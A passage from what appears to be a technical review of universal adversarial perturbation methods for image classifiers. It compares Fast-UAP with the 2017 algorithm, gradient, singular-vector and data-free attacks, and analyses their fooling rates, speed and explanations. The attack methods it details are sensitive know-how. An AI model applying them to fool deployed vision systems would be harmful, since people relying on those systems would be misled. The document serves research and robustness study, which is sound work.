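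| 2 | (−2.4, 3.2) or (3, 4) | −0.6 or 0.6 | (3, 4) | (8, 4) | 8.94 |
| 3 | none needed | | none | (8, 4) | 8.94 |

After two steps, v fools the classifier on all three pictures and is still under the cap of 10. The 2017 algorithm would still step to the old boundary each time, because that step is shorter than the one to the new boundary, and it would fail as before. The example depends on where the second boundary lies. With only two labels, each picture has one candidate, so the reconstruction would take the same steps as the 2017 algorithm.

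Each candidate rⱼ points directly against ∇gⱼ, the gradient of the gap gⱼ between the original label's score and the rival's. The cosine in step 2 therefore simplifies to

cos(rⱼ, v) = −( ∇gⱼ · v ) / ( ‖∇gⱼ‖₂ ‖v‖₂ )

The gap gⱼ no longer appears, so the distance to the boundary doesn't affect the choice. The program could pick a distant boundary over a near one for a slightly higher cosine, and the step could be so long that clipping removes most of it. Checking only the ten or so highest-scoring labels, a common shortcut in DeepFool, would probably avoid many of these cases.

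The formula also favours labels whose scores v already raises relative to the original label's. An implementation of it may therefore choose the same few labels repeatedly, which would make the dominant labels that universal perturbations tend to produce even more common. Counting how often each new label appears under both algorithms would test this.

Choosing by cosine can only help if some candidates already point partly in the direction of v. If all 999 pointed in random directions, the best cosine would typically be about 0.008. A step of length 95 would then lengthen v by less than 1 more than a perpendicular step of the same length. The method therefore depends on the shared directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, even though Dai and Shu present it as a remedy for arbitrary directions.

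This adds little computation, because DeepFool already needs the gradient for every rival class it checks, and comparing a candidate with v takes one dot product. But the chosen boundary is often further away, so DeepFool may need more iterations to reach it, and any time saved must come from processing fewer images.

Reproducing Fast-UAP this way still involves several choices. DeepFool usually takes several rounds, and the program could compare v with either the step from the current round or the total of all rounds so far. It could also choose a rival once or choose again in each round. Another choice is how many labels to check, since checking more labels offers more directions but requires computing more gradients. Two faithful implementations could therefore produce different perturbations and running times.

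### Publication history

Dai and Shu, of Shanghai University, posted the preprint on 4 November 2019 and revised it on 16 December 2019 and 6 January 2020. The journal version followed in January 2021. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists it in *Neurocomputing*, Volume 422 (2021), pages 109 to 117, with "expediting" instead of "speeding up" in the title.

*An Optimized Algorithm for Speeding up Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generation* (2021), a conference paper published the same month, makes nearly the same argument. It also attributes the 2017 algorithm's slowness to ignoring orientations, and its own algorithm adds up perturbations that point in similar directions. It reports that this algorithm is more efficient on ImageNet and needs fewer training images, with "nearly the same fooling rate" as the 2017 algorithm, whereas Dai and Shu report a higher fooling rate than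 the 2017 algorithm's.

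## How much faster and stronger is Fast-UAP, and does its explanation hold?

In Dai and Shu's tests, Fast-UAP reached a fooling rate of 60% more than three times as fast as the 2017 algorithm on one network, and its final perturbations fooled more images on all seven networks. Their argument about vector lengths predicts the gain in speed but doesn't obviously predict the higher fooling rate, which they observed and left for future work to explain.

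### The speed tests

Dai and Shu attacked DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. They built the perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per label, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. Both methods ran on the same machine with no other jobs.

They set several target fooling rates above 50% and recorded how much time and how many images each method needed to reach them. The text of the paper gives approximate figures for two cases:

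| Reaching a 60% fooling rate | 2017 algorithm | Fast-UAP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, DenseNet-121 | 5,100 seconds | 1,500 seconds | 3.4 |
| Images, ResNet-50 | 6,500 | 2,500 | 2.6 |

Dai and Shu report that Fast-UAP was faster and needed fewer images on every network. They could compare only four networks at the 80% target because the 2017 algorithm never reached it on the other three.

The two examples come from different networks, so they don't show how long each method spends per image. A step chosen by cosine may take longer to compute than a minimal one. If Fast-UAP reduced the number of images by a larger proportion than the total time on the same network, it would be spending longer on each image.

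The image counts are also ambiguous, because Dai and Shu don't say whether they stopped partway through a pass or used smaller sets. If they stopped during the first pass, the test measures only how quickly v improves at the start. If they made several passes over smaller sets, it instead measures how few images an attacker has to collect.

A target of 60% is also well below the rate either method eventually reaches. Dai and Shu don't report how long each method takes to reach its highest rate, which an attacker who wants the strongest possible perturbation needs to know.

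### The fooling rates

In the second experiment, Dai and Shu ran both methods until the fooling rate stopped rising. They then tested each perturbation on the network used to build it (white-box) and on the other six (black-box). The black-box figures in this table are averages over those six networks.

| Network used to build v | White-box: 2017 | White-box: Fast-UAP | Gain (points) | Black-box: 2017 | Black-box: Fast-UAP | Gain (points) |
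|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 81.5% | 90.7% | 9.1 | 50.0% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.0% | 94.9% | 7.8 | 21.0% | 28.1% | 7.1 |
| VGG-16 | 77.3% | 84.5% | 7.2 | 58.8% | 67.0% | 8.3 |
| VGG-19 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 4.3 | 56.0% | 63.0% | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 89.6% | 8.2 | 51.6% | 59.3% | 7.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 83.8% | 90.7% | 6.8 | 49.5% | 58.6% | 9.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.9% | 80.9% | 3.1 | 44.8% | 58.3% | 13.6 |
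| Average | 80.7% | 87.4% | 6.6 | 47.4% | 56.8% | 9.4 |

The abstract gives an average gain of 9% "in white-box attacks and black-box attacks". This figure is in percentage points and covers all 49 pairs of networks, 42 of which are black-box. The white-box gain averages 6.64 points, ranging from 3.06 on ResNeXt-101 to 9.14 on DenseNet-121.

Fast-UAP gained more percentage points in the black-box tests than in the white-box tests, but white-box attacks had less room to improve. In the white-box tests, it reduced the share of images that kept their label from 19.3% to 12.6%, or by about a third. In the black-box tests, it reduced that share from 52.6% to 43.2%, or by less than a fifth.

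### How reliable is the comparison?

The test set has 50,000 images, so random variation in which images were chosen can't explain even the smallest white-box gain. Random variation in building the perturbation v is harder to rule out, because Dai and Shu mention no repeated runs. Two runs of a later method by Zhang and colleagues on VGG-16 differed by only 0.05 points, but Fast-UAP could vary more because it takes its initial direction from a single random image.

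Still, Fast-UAP won on all seven networks. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about one time in 128. The 49 pairs add less evidence than they seem to, because they involve only seven perturbations per method.

Dai and Shu's comparison with the 2017 algorithm looks fair for the VGG networks. Their runs of it fooled VGG-16 on 77.3% of images and VGG-19 on 76.1%, close to the 78.3% and 77.8% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported and well above the 59% and 54% that Kühne and Tödtli had reached.

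On GoogLeNet, however, the 2017 algorithm fooled the network on 87.0% of images in Dai and Shu's tests, compared with 78.9% in the original paper. Perturbations built on GoogLeNet also transferred much less well to the two VGG networks, fooling them on about 21% of images instead of 39% to 40%. For transfer between the two VGG networks, the two papers' black-box rates agree to within four points. Dai and Shu probably used a GoogLeNet with different trained weights. This doesn't affect their comparison of the two methods, which attacked the same network, but it makes their 94.9% a poor figure to compare with results from other papers.

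An undocumented setting could have favoured Fast-UAP. Dai and Shu write that they ran both methods under the same conditions, but they don't say how many rival labels DeepFool checked, which affects the strength of v. Fast-UAP chooses among candidate steps by cosine, so they had an obvious reason to check more labels when running it. If they did so only for Fast-UAP, part of its gain would come from that. The preprint doesn't link to any code that would settle the question.

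The comparison also leaves out every other fast method. Dai and Shu cite two methods that train a neural network to generate universal perturbations, but they test neither. The gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues was another obvious competitor to include, but they don't cite it. It had appeared a year earlier, and its developers describe it as 13 times faster than the standard method. That speedup is about four times Fast-UAP's, but the two figures come from different experiments, so they don't establish how the methods compare in speed.

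In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues repeat the 9% gain without retesting it, and their table of white-box fooling rates omits Fast-UAP. Adding it for the two VGG networks, where the baselines agree, gives this comparison:

| Method | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm, original result | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| 2017 algorithm, run by Dai and Shu | 77.3% | 76.1% |
| GAP (2018), which trains a network to generate v | 83.7% | 80.1% |
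| Fast-UAP (2019) | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| DF-UAP (2020), a gradient method | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Cos-UAP (2021), a gradient method | 97.4% | 96.4% |

On these networks, Fast-UAP did about as well as a method published a year before it. Later gradient methods did 10 to 16 points better. Fast-UAP therefore improved the 2017 algorithm but did not come close to the highest rate possible under the same cap. No one seems to have published an independent rerun.

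### Two similar papers

*An Optimized Algorithm for Speeding up Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generation*, the conference paper with nearly the same argument, came from Beijing University of Technology. It doesn't cite Dai and Shu, whose preprint had been public for about eleven months when the conference took place in October 2020. Eleven of its fifteen references also appear in the preprint, but most of these are standard works on image networks and adversarial attacks, so the overlap doesn't show whether the two groups worked independently.

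The Beijing paper supports the gain in speed, but it reports "nearly the same fooling rate" for both methods, while Dai and Shu report a higher rate for Fast-UAP. Whether these results conflict depends on when the Beijing researchers stopped each method. If they stopped both at the same target rate, as Dai and Shu did in their speed test, the rates would be nearly equal by design. If they let both run to their highest rate, they did not reproduce Dai and Shu's average gain of 6.6 points.

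*Fast Universal Adversarial Perturbation* has almost the same name as Fast-UAP but describes a different method. It extends DeepFool to compute a perturbation for a small batch of images at once, so the loop no longer handles them one by one. It too reports a gain in speed, but its fooling rate is nearly the same as the 2017 algorithm's, so making the loop faster doesn't by itself make v stronger.

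### Does length explain the speed?

Dai and Shu argue that the 2017 algorithm is slow because steps with arbitrary orientations keep v from growing. The formula for the length of a sum makes it possible to check how much this matters. Suppose every step has a length of 95, which is typical for GoogLeNet, and the same cosine with the current v. With a positive or zero cosine, v keeps growing. With a negative cosine of −c, it stops growing when the two terms that the step adds to its squared length cancel:

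‖Δv‖² − 2c ‖v‖ ‖Δv‖ = 0, so ‖v‖ = ‖Δv‖ / (2c)

Clipping limits v to a Euclidean length of about 3,880. The table shows how v would approach that length if clipping removed nothing from it before then.

| Cosine of each step with v | What happens to the length of v |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | reaches 3,880 after about 75 steps |
| 0.1 | reaches 3,880 after about 300 steps |
| 0 | reaches 3,880 after about 1,670 steps |
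| −0.02 | stops growing near 2,375 |
| −0.05 | stops growing near 950 |
| −0.1 | stops growing near 475 |

Steps with truly arbitrary orientations would be almost perpendicular to v (the row for a cosine of 0), and v would grow much more slowly than with aligned steps, as Dai and Shu say. But on ResNet-50, the 2017 algorithm needed about 6,500 images to reach 60%. If it did so in a single pass, v failed on more than 40% of those images, and each failure added a step, making at least 2,600 steps in all, far more than 1,670. Unless steps on ResNet-50 are much shorter than on GoogLeNet, v would have reached the cap well before it reached the target, and its length could not have limited its progress for the rest of the run.

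The explanation is more convincing if the steps tend to point slightly against v rather than in arbitrary directions. This is plausible because the algorithm skips pictures that v already fools. An average cosine of only −0.05 between the steps and v would hold v at a quarter of its maximum length. Fast-UAP would largely avoid this problem, since its rule should rarely choose steps that oppose v. Whether the length argument explains the speed therefore depends on the average cosine, which nobody has reported.

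### Does length explain the higher fooling rate?

Both methods put the same cap on v, and in the second experiment Dai and Shu ran both until they stopped improving. If Fast-UAP only made v grow faster, the 2017 algorithm should have caught up. Length could explain the 6.6-point gap only if the 2017 algorithm's final v were still shorter.

That could happen in two ways. The steps could oppose v slightly, so that it stops growing below the cap, as in the last three rows of the table. Clipping could also keep v short, even with perpendicular steps. If successive steps push a pixel value up and down at random, the value is about equally likely to end up anywhere between −10 and 10. A v made of such values has a length of about 2,240. If the steps mostly push each value the same way, the values collect at 10 and −10, and the length approaches 3,880. Fast-UAP's v could therefore be as much as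 1.7 times as long as one made from perpendicular steps under the same cap.

So the cap doesn't rule out the length explanation, but other evidence suggests that length is not the main factor. Random noise of the same length as a universal perturbation fools a network on far fewer images. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022), a random vector had to be five times as long as the universal one to fool a network on 40% of images.

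These comparisons use random vectors, which are easy to beat. The 2017 results allow a stricter comparison. On VGG-16, a v with a Euclidean length of at most 2,000 fooled 90.3% of validation images, while Fast-UAP's v, which could be up to 3,880 long, fooled 84.5%. On VGG-19 the rates were 84.5% and 80.4%. The Euclidean cap permits some directions that clipping forbids, but if length mattered most, Fast-UAP's higher length limit should have given it the advantage.

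Results from methods that directly control the length of v support the same conclusion. *An Universal Adversarial Attack Method Based on Spherical Projection* restricts the search to vectors of one fixed length, so only the direction can improve. It reports a success rate more than 10% higher than its baseline's. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Universal perturbation generation method of neural network based on differential evolution*, included shorter vectors in their search. They found perturbations that were shorter and up to 11.8 points more effective than those from an earlier attack restricted to a sphere. They report that, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the 2017 algorithm's v had a length of 2 and fooled the network on 55.7% of the training images, while theirs had a length of 1.981 and fooled it on 85.0%.

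Vectors of nearly equal length differed by 29 points, so direction can matter a lot. But the methods that produced them search quite differently from Fast-UAP, and this comparison doesn't establish how long Dai and Shu's vectors were. Their 6.6-point gain could still come partly from length.

### Shared directions as an alternative

Choosing steps by cosine could also improve the direction of v. Boundaries around different images have related normals, so a step for one image may contain a part that also helps with others. The rest helps only with that image. As many steps are added, the shared parts build up while the rest largely average out, leaving v made mostly of shared parts. A new step with a high cosine to v is therefore likely to have a large shared part.

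Suppose each step has a length of 1 and a part of length a along a single direction shared by all images. The rest of each step is perpendicular to the shared direction and to the rest of every other step. After n steps, the shared parts add up to na, but the rest adds up to only √(n(1 − a²)). For 100 steps this gives:

| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part of v | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Rest of v | 9.9 | 9.8 |
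| Length of v | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Cosine between v and the shared direction | 0.71 | 0.90 |

If choosing by cosine doubles the shared part of each step, v becomes 58% longer, as Dai and Shu would expect, and also turns towards the shared direction. If we shrink both vectors to the same length, the one on the right still has a 27% larger component in the shared direction, which works on every image. The extra length would then be partly a side effect of the better direction.

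With unlimited steps, v would approach the shared direction in both columns. But under the cap, each new step displaces part of the earlier ones, so v effectively holds only a limited number of steps. The advantage could therefore last however long the 2017 algorithm runs, which would explain the higher final rate.

This account is weakest at the start of the run, when v is just one image's minimal perturbation. Steps chosen to match it could reinforce that image's peculiarities instead of anything the images share. The method works only if the first few steps have enough in common to guide the later ones. Gradient methods have a related problem. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes vanishing gradients when each update uses only a small batch of images.

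Dai and Shu's black-box results fit the idea of shared directions, particularly for ResNeXt-101, where the white-box rate rose by only 3.1 points but the average rate on the other six networks rose by 13.6. One would expect this if Fast-UAP replaced parts of v that work only on ResNeXt-101 with parts that work on many networks. The results don't prove it, because a longer v in the same direction could have a similar effect if the images that still failed to fool ResNeXt-101 were unusually hard cases.

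The gain may instead come from Fast-UAP taking longer steps than the 2017 algorithm. Longer steps push more pixel values to the cap. They also carry each picture further past its boundary, because DeepFool lengthens every step by a fixed percentage. Neither effect depends on the steps having similar orientations.

### Measurements that would decide

The simplest test needs only the final perturbations. For each network, researchers could shrink Fast-UAP's v to the Euclidean length of the 2017 algorithm's v, which keeps its direction and respects the cap, and measure the fooling rate again. If the lead disappeared, length would explain it. If most of the lead remained, the direction must be better. (If Fast-UAP's v turned out to be the shorter of the two, the length explanation would fail at once.)

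Even a better direction might not be one that images share. Researchers could check this by computing minimal perturbations for images that neither method had used, taking the first 100 singular vectors of the matrix of their directions, and measuring what fraction of the squared length of each method's v lies in the span of those vectors. For a random vector, the fraction would be about 0.07%. If alignment favours shared directions, the fraction should be clearly larger for Fast-UAP's v than for the 2017 algorithm's.

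To test the argument about speed, researchers would need to record the length of v and the cosine of each step during the run. The results would support Dai and Shu if the 2017 algorithm's average cosine were below zero and v stayed well short of the cap. If v reached its final length early and the fooling rate kept rising for thousands of images afterwards, the slow part of the run would be the search for a good direction.

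Separating the effects of orientation and step length requires a third algorithm, which would choose among DeepFool's candidate steps at random but match Fast-UAP's step lengths. If it achieved the same fooling rates as Fast-UAP, the cosine rule would be unnecessary because longer steps alone would be enough.

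## Do gradient and singular-vector methods produce universal perturbations faster?

Fast-UAP keeps the slowest part of the 2017 algorithm, the loop that runs DeepFool on one image after another. Several other methods, two of them older than Fast-UAP, drop this loop and follow the gradient of a single quantity averaged over many images. This takes minutes instead of hours, and the best of these methods also fool the network on more images.

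### Raising the average loss

A network learns by lowering its loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training changes the network's weights to bring the average loss down. Shafahi and colleagues leave the weights alone and change v to push the average loss up:

maximise (1/N) Σ loss(xᵢ + v), subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

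Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single picture can dominate the average. Suppose one perturbation lowers the correct label's probability to 5% on each of four pictures, and another label becomes the most likely on all of them. Each picture's loss is 3.0, so the average is also 3.0. A second perturbation leaves the probability at 90% on three pictures but lowers it to two in a billion on the fourth, a loss of 20. Its average is 5.1, although it fools the network on only one picture. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each picture's loss at a value β. With β = 9, the second perturbation's average falls to 2.3, below the first one's 3.0. On the network Inception-V3, their attack worked better with this cap than without it.

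The algorithm is short:

1. Take a small group of pictures, called a mini-batch.
2. Compute the gradient of their average capped loss with respect to v.
3. Raise every entry of v by a fixed amount where the gradient is positive, and lower it by the same amount where the gradient is negative.
4. Clip every entry to the cap, and go on to the next mini-batch.

This method computes one gradient per picture, far fewer than DeepFool needs, and a graphics card can process the whole mini-batch at once.

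Step 3 uses only the gradient's sign. Shafahi and colleagues compared this rule with others on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 95.2% of test images correctly. Plain gradient steps reduced the network's accuracy to 42.6%, while sign steps reduced it to 13.8%. Momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step, and Adam, which also rescales the step for each entry, did about as well as sign steps.

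Sign steps largely solve the problem of v growing slowly. On ImageNet, a step of 1 in each of 150,528 entries has a Euclidean length of 388, about four times the length of a typical DeepFool perturbation for GoogLeNet. Even if successive steps were perpendicular, v would reach a length of 2,000 after about 27 steps, ignoring the clipping. Any improvement long after that must come mostly from a better direction.

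### The timings

Shafahi and colleagues ran their method and the 2017 algorithm on the same 5,000 ImageNet images and stopped both after ten passes. In their results, they call GoogLeNet by its other name, InceptionV1.

| | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time, 2017 algorithm | 9,856 seconds | 6,076 seconds |
| Time, gradient method | 482 seconds | 953 seconds |
| Speed-up | 20 times | 6 times |
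| Accuracy without v | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy with v from the 2017 algorithm | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy with v from the gradient method | 19.8% | 22.5% |

The gradient method was faster on both networks and did more damage, cutting the accuracy of ResNet-152 from 76.8% to 16.4%. It still needs a fair number of images. On Inception-V3, the attack became much stronger once the training images outnumbered the 1,000 labels.

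We can't tell from these timings whether the gradient method is faster than Fast-UAP. Dai and Shu recorded how long Fast-UAP took to reach a chosen fooling rate, such as about 1,500 seconds for 60% on DenseNet-121, whereas Shafahi and colleagues recorded the time for ten passes. The networks, machines and training sets also differ. The fooling rates can't be worked out from the accuracies either. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 19.8%, which is consistent with a fooling rate anywhere from about 50% to about 80%. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same machine and plot the fooling rate against time.

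Liu and colleagues later tested the gradient method with 10,000 images and 20 passes. It fooled GoogLeNet on 90.7% of validation images and VGG-16 on 93.5%, compared with Fast-UAP's 84.5% on VGG-16. The VGG-16 result is also well above the most that Shafahi and colleagues could have reached, about 78%, because their network still classified 22.5% of images correctly. Liu and colleagues used twice as many images and passes as Shafahi and colleagues. They also computed the loss from the network's prediction for the clean image, which matches the fooling rate more closely than the correct label does.

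*Fast Universal Adversarial Perturbation* processes pictures in batches with a version of DeepFool called multiDeepFool, but keeps DeepFool's objective. This made generation faster but the perturbations no stronger. The gradient method's greater strength therefore probably comes from its objective or its sign steps.

### Gradients that cancel

Averaging gradients over a batch also solves part of the orientation problem. In the earlier model of steps with a shared part, if each image's gradient has length 1 and a shared part of length 0.1, averaging over B images keeps the shared part at 0.1 but shrinks the rest by a factor of √B.

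| Images per batch | Cosine between the average gradient and the shared direction | Cosine between the averages of two separate batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues measured the agreement between successive gradients in practice, using the cosine between them. As in this simple model, the directions were unstable with small batches and became more stable as batch size grew. The fooling rate also rose with batch size at first, but fell when batches were very large. The researchers attribute this drop to a known problem in training networks, where large batches tend to lead to solutions that work less well on new data. The randomness of small batches helps the search escape such solutions.

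Taking signs makes the disagreement between small batches more harmful. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with four entries of two successive gradients:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sign of the first | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign of the second | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of the signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
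| Sum of the gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Sign of that sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sign steps cancel in entries 1 and 4, where the gradients are largest, because taking the sign gives an entry of −0.01 the same weight as an entry of 1.00. Adding the gradients before taking the sign avoids this. To a first approximation, the sum of the two sign steps, (0, 2, 2, 0), raises the combined loss of the two batches by 0.94, its dot product with the summed gradient. The sign of the summed gradient, (1, 1, 1, 1), is a shorter move but raises the loss by 2.15. The cosine between the gradients is exactly 0 over these four entries, so sign steps can lose most of their effect even when the gradients don't oppose each other.

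Stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), by Liu and colleagues, applies this idea on a larger scale. It takes a batch of 250 images and makes many trial steps from v, each with the gradient of a small random group from the batch. It then returns to v and makes one real step along the sign of the summed gradients. To check that the extra gradients alone don't explain the improvement, the researchers also tried keeping the trial steps instead of returning to v. That version computed just as many gradients but did clearly worse.

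SGA is slower than the ordinary gradient method it improves. For VGG-16, each real step requires 100 trial steps with ten images each, or 1,000 image gradients, compared with 250 for the ordinary method. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, SGA requires twice as many gradients as the ordinary method.

Its best perturbations fooled AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 on 95.93% of images on average in white-box tests. This figure comes from SGA with momentum. Averaging the separate results gives a fuller comparison:

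| Average white-box fooling rate | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch gradient method | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 95.9% |

SGA adds 2.5 points without momentum but only 0.8 with it. This makes sense because momentum also adds gradients before taking the sign, so both techniques address the same cancellation. Momentum does so with almost no extra computation. SGA's advantage was larger with only 500 training images, where it averaged 78.6%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary gradient method and 28.7% for the 2017 algorithm.

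These results support the idea behind Fast-UAP that steps with conflicting orientations are inefficient. Fast-UAP chooses a step aligned with the current v, which could reinforce a poor early direction, whereas SGA adds up many gradients without favouring those that resemble v. Because all sign steps have the same length, longer steps can't explain SGA's higher fooling rate. Its final v could still be longer, since less cancellation would leave more entries at the cap.

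### Other ways to score a perturbation

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues kept the mini-batch approach but replaced the cross-entropy loss. Their method, DF-UAP, lowers the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest rival score:

loss = max( s_y(x + v) − max s_j(x + v), −κ ), taking the inner maximum over all labels j other than y

The gap is positive while the correct label y has the highest score. Once another label's score exceeds y's by κ, the loss stops changing, so the image no longer affects the gradient. κ therefore serves the same purpose as the cap β. With 1,000 Adam steps on batches of 32 images, DF-UAP had an average fooling rate of 92.9% on the five networks, almost the same as the plain gradient method in the later tests by Liu and colleagues.

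The following year, Zhang and colleagues introduced Cos-UAP, which needs no labels. It minimises

cos( s(x), s(x + v) )

where s is the vector of all the network's scores. This cosine compares two outputs, whereas the one in Fast-UAP compares two perturbations. Suppose a picture's scores are (10, 2, 1). If v halves them to (5, 1, 0.5), the network becomes less confident but keeps its answer, and the cosine stays at 1. If v changes them to (2, 10, 1), the label changes and the cosine falls to 0.39. The cosine therefore gives no credit for merely shrinking all the scores.

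Cos-UAP fooled the five networks on 94.2% of images on average. It took about a minute on one graphics card, while the researchers say the 2017 algorithm needs several hours. They also tried the opposite approach, which makes the scores for x + v as similar as possible to those for v alone. A perturbation's own features may dominate the result, but aiming directly for that dominance was less effective, fooling ResNet-152 on 80.2% of images compared with 90.2% for Cos-UAP.

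AT-UAP, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, combines per-image and universal attacks at the level of the network's features. It averaged 94.9% on the same networks. The plain gradient method with momentum did slightly better in Liu and colleagues' tests, at 95.2%. Much of the apparent progress from new losses may therefore come from the choice of update rule.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

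Another fast method makes no use of labels or of the network's final output. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the v that most disturbs one hidden layer. Let f(x) be that layer's output for picture x, and let J(x) be its Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each output changes with each pixel value. For a small v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v

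They therefore choose v to maximise

Σ ‖J(xᵢ)v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖∞ = 10

where the sum runs over a small batch of pictures and ‖·‖_q^q adds up the absolute values of the entries, each raised to the power q. The solution is a generalised singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of one another.

For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes. The researchers avoid storing it by using the power method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. With q = 2, the method multiplies v by the matrix, multiplies the result by the transposed matrix, takes the signs, and repeats.

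For example, suppose a layer has a single unit, and adding (u₁, u₂) to a two-pixel picture changes the unit's output by u₁ − 3u₂ on one picture and by u₂ on another. If we start with v = (1, 1), the outputs change by −2 and 1. Multiplying these changes by the transposed matrix gives −2 × (1, −3) + 1 × (0, 1) = (−2, 7), and its signs give the new v, (−1, 1). The outputs now change by −4 and 1, so the sum of their squares has risen from 5 to 17. Another round gives the same v, and scaling it to the cap of 10 per pixel gives (−10, 10). The objective has the same value for v and −v, because both disturb the layer equally.

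With only 64 images, the method fooled VGG-19 on more than 60% of the validation set. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that it takes about a minute to reach a 60% fooling rate with 32 images and 30 rounds. In their tests, the 2017 algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached about 20%. This comparison favors their method because the 2017 algorithm performs poorly with few images, and they estimate that it would need about 3,000 to reach 60%.

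However, more images barely improve the singular-vector method, and its fooling rate levelled off at about 63% on VGG-19. In the main experiment, the best layer gave 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. One reason may be that a large disturbance inside the network doesn't always change the label. On VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times as large as another's but a slightly lower fooling rate, 50% compared with 52%.

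### A universal direction from many gradients

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which studies networks that decode radio signals, uses orientation more directly than Fast-UAP does. Its method, UAP-PCA, finds the line along which the gradients of many signals are most concentrated. The paper takes this idea from Choi and Farnia's *Universal adversarial directions* (2022).

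Let qᵢ be the gradient of the loss at signal i, and let u be a direction of length 1. If the loss is smooth enough, moving the signal by αu raises its loss by at least

α(u · qᵢ) − (β/2)α²

where β now limits how quickly the gradient can change. The best α for that signal is (u · qᵢ)/β, which guarantees a rise of (u · qᵢ)²/(2β). Averaged over all the signals, this guarantee is largest when u is the leading eigenvector of the average of the matrices qᵢqᵢᵀ. This vector is the gradients' first principal component, computed without first subtracting their mean. It is also the ordinary singular vector that Khrulkov and Oseledets' method would find, with Euclidean norms, if the "layer" were the loss itself.

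The derivation lets the size and sign of α vary between signals, but a universal perturbation has to use the same α for all of them. Suppose two signals have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The leading direction is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the first gradient and −0.95 with the second, so moving both signals along it raises one loss and lowers the other by the same amount, to first order. The average gradient is (0, 1). Its cosine with each gradient is only 0.32, but moving along it raises both losses. UAP-PCA should therefore work best when the gradients mostly agree in sign along the leading direction, or when the boundaries curve so that a step either way along it does harm.

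The method worked well in the experiments. This table gives the error rates for one decoder, ECCT, on a code that sends 48 bits of information as 64 bits, at the highest signal quality tested. Every perturbation was at most a thousandth as long as the signal.

| Perturbation | Messages decoded with an error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,200 |
| Random noise | 1 in 1,700 |
| Universal, by gradient steps | 1 in 360 |
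| Universal, by UAP-PCA | 1 in 150 |
| Computed for each signal separately | 1 in 33 |

UAP-PCA did more harm than the gradient method in all 24 combinations of decoder, code and signal quality. This is surprising, since the gradient method raises the average loss directly, while UAP-PCA maximises only a lower bound that allows a different α for each signal. The gradient search may have stopped too early or converged to a poor solution.

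The paper also proves that the error in the estimated direction shrinks like 1/√N as the number of signals, N, grows. But the error bound also depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. When several directions are almost equally good, as they seem to be for images, the gap is small and the guarantee becomes weak. The resulting perturbation could still be effective, because any of those directions might work. UAP-PCA's results on short radio signals don't show how it would compare with SGA on ImageNet.

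### Doing without training images

All the methods above need suitable inputs, but an attacker may have the network without its training data. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, proposed the first method that needs no images. It adjusts v to produce strong activations in the network's layers, so that v will overwhelm the features of any image it is added to. *TRM-UAP* (Liu, 2023) describes this as the general approach of data-free attacks, which start from random noise and maximise convolutional feature activations instead of a classification loss.

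Fast Feature Fool, an early method, fooled VGG-16 on only 47.1% of images and GoogLeNet on 56.4%. Later methods did better by using substitutes for ImageNet photographs. DF-UAP used COCO photographs and had an average fooling rate of 86.1% over the five networks. Cos-UAP used artificial jigsaw patterns, designed to imitate some properties of natural images, and averaged 84.1%.

*Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) introduces IntriUAP, which uses the network's weights to compute a universal perturbation. Common nonlinear layers, such as ReLU, never increase the distance between two inputs, so only the linear layers can stretch a perturbation. Each linear layer stretches its leading singular vector the most. IntriUAP follows the perturbation v through the network and adjusts it to line up with that vector at every linear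 layer.

Yan and Tian prove that a network can't stretch a perturbation by more than the product of its linear layers' maximum stretches. The actual stretch may be smaller. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. The limit is 3 × 3 = 9, but the two layers together stretch every vector by exactly 3, because they stretch different directions most. IntriUAP can only look for a compromise between layers, and the theorem doesn't show how good that compromise will be.

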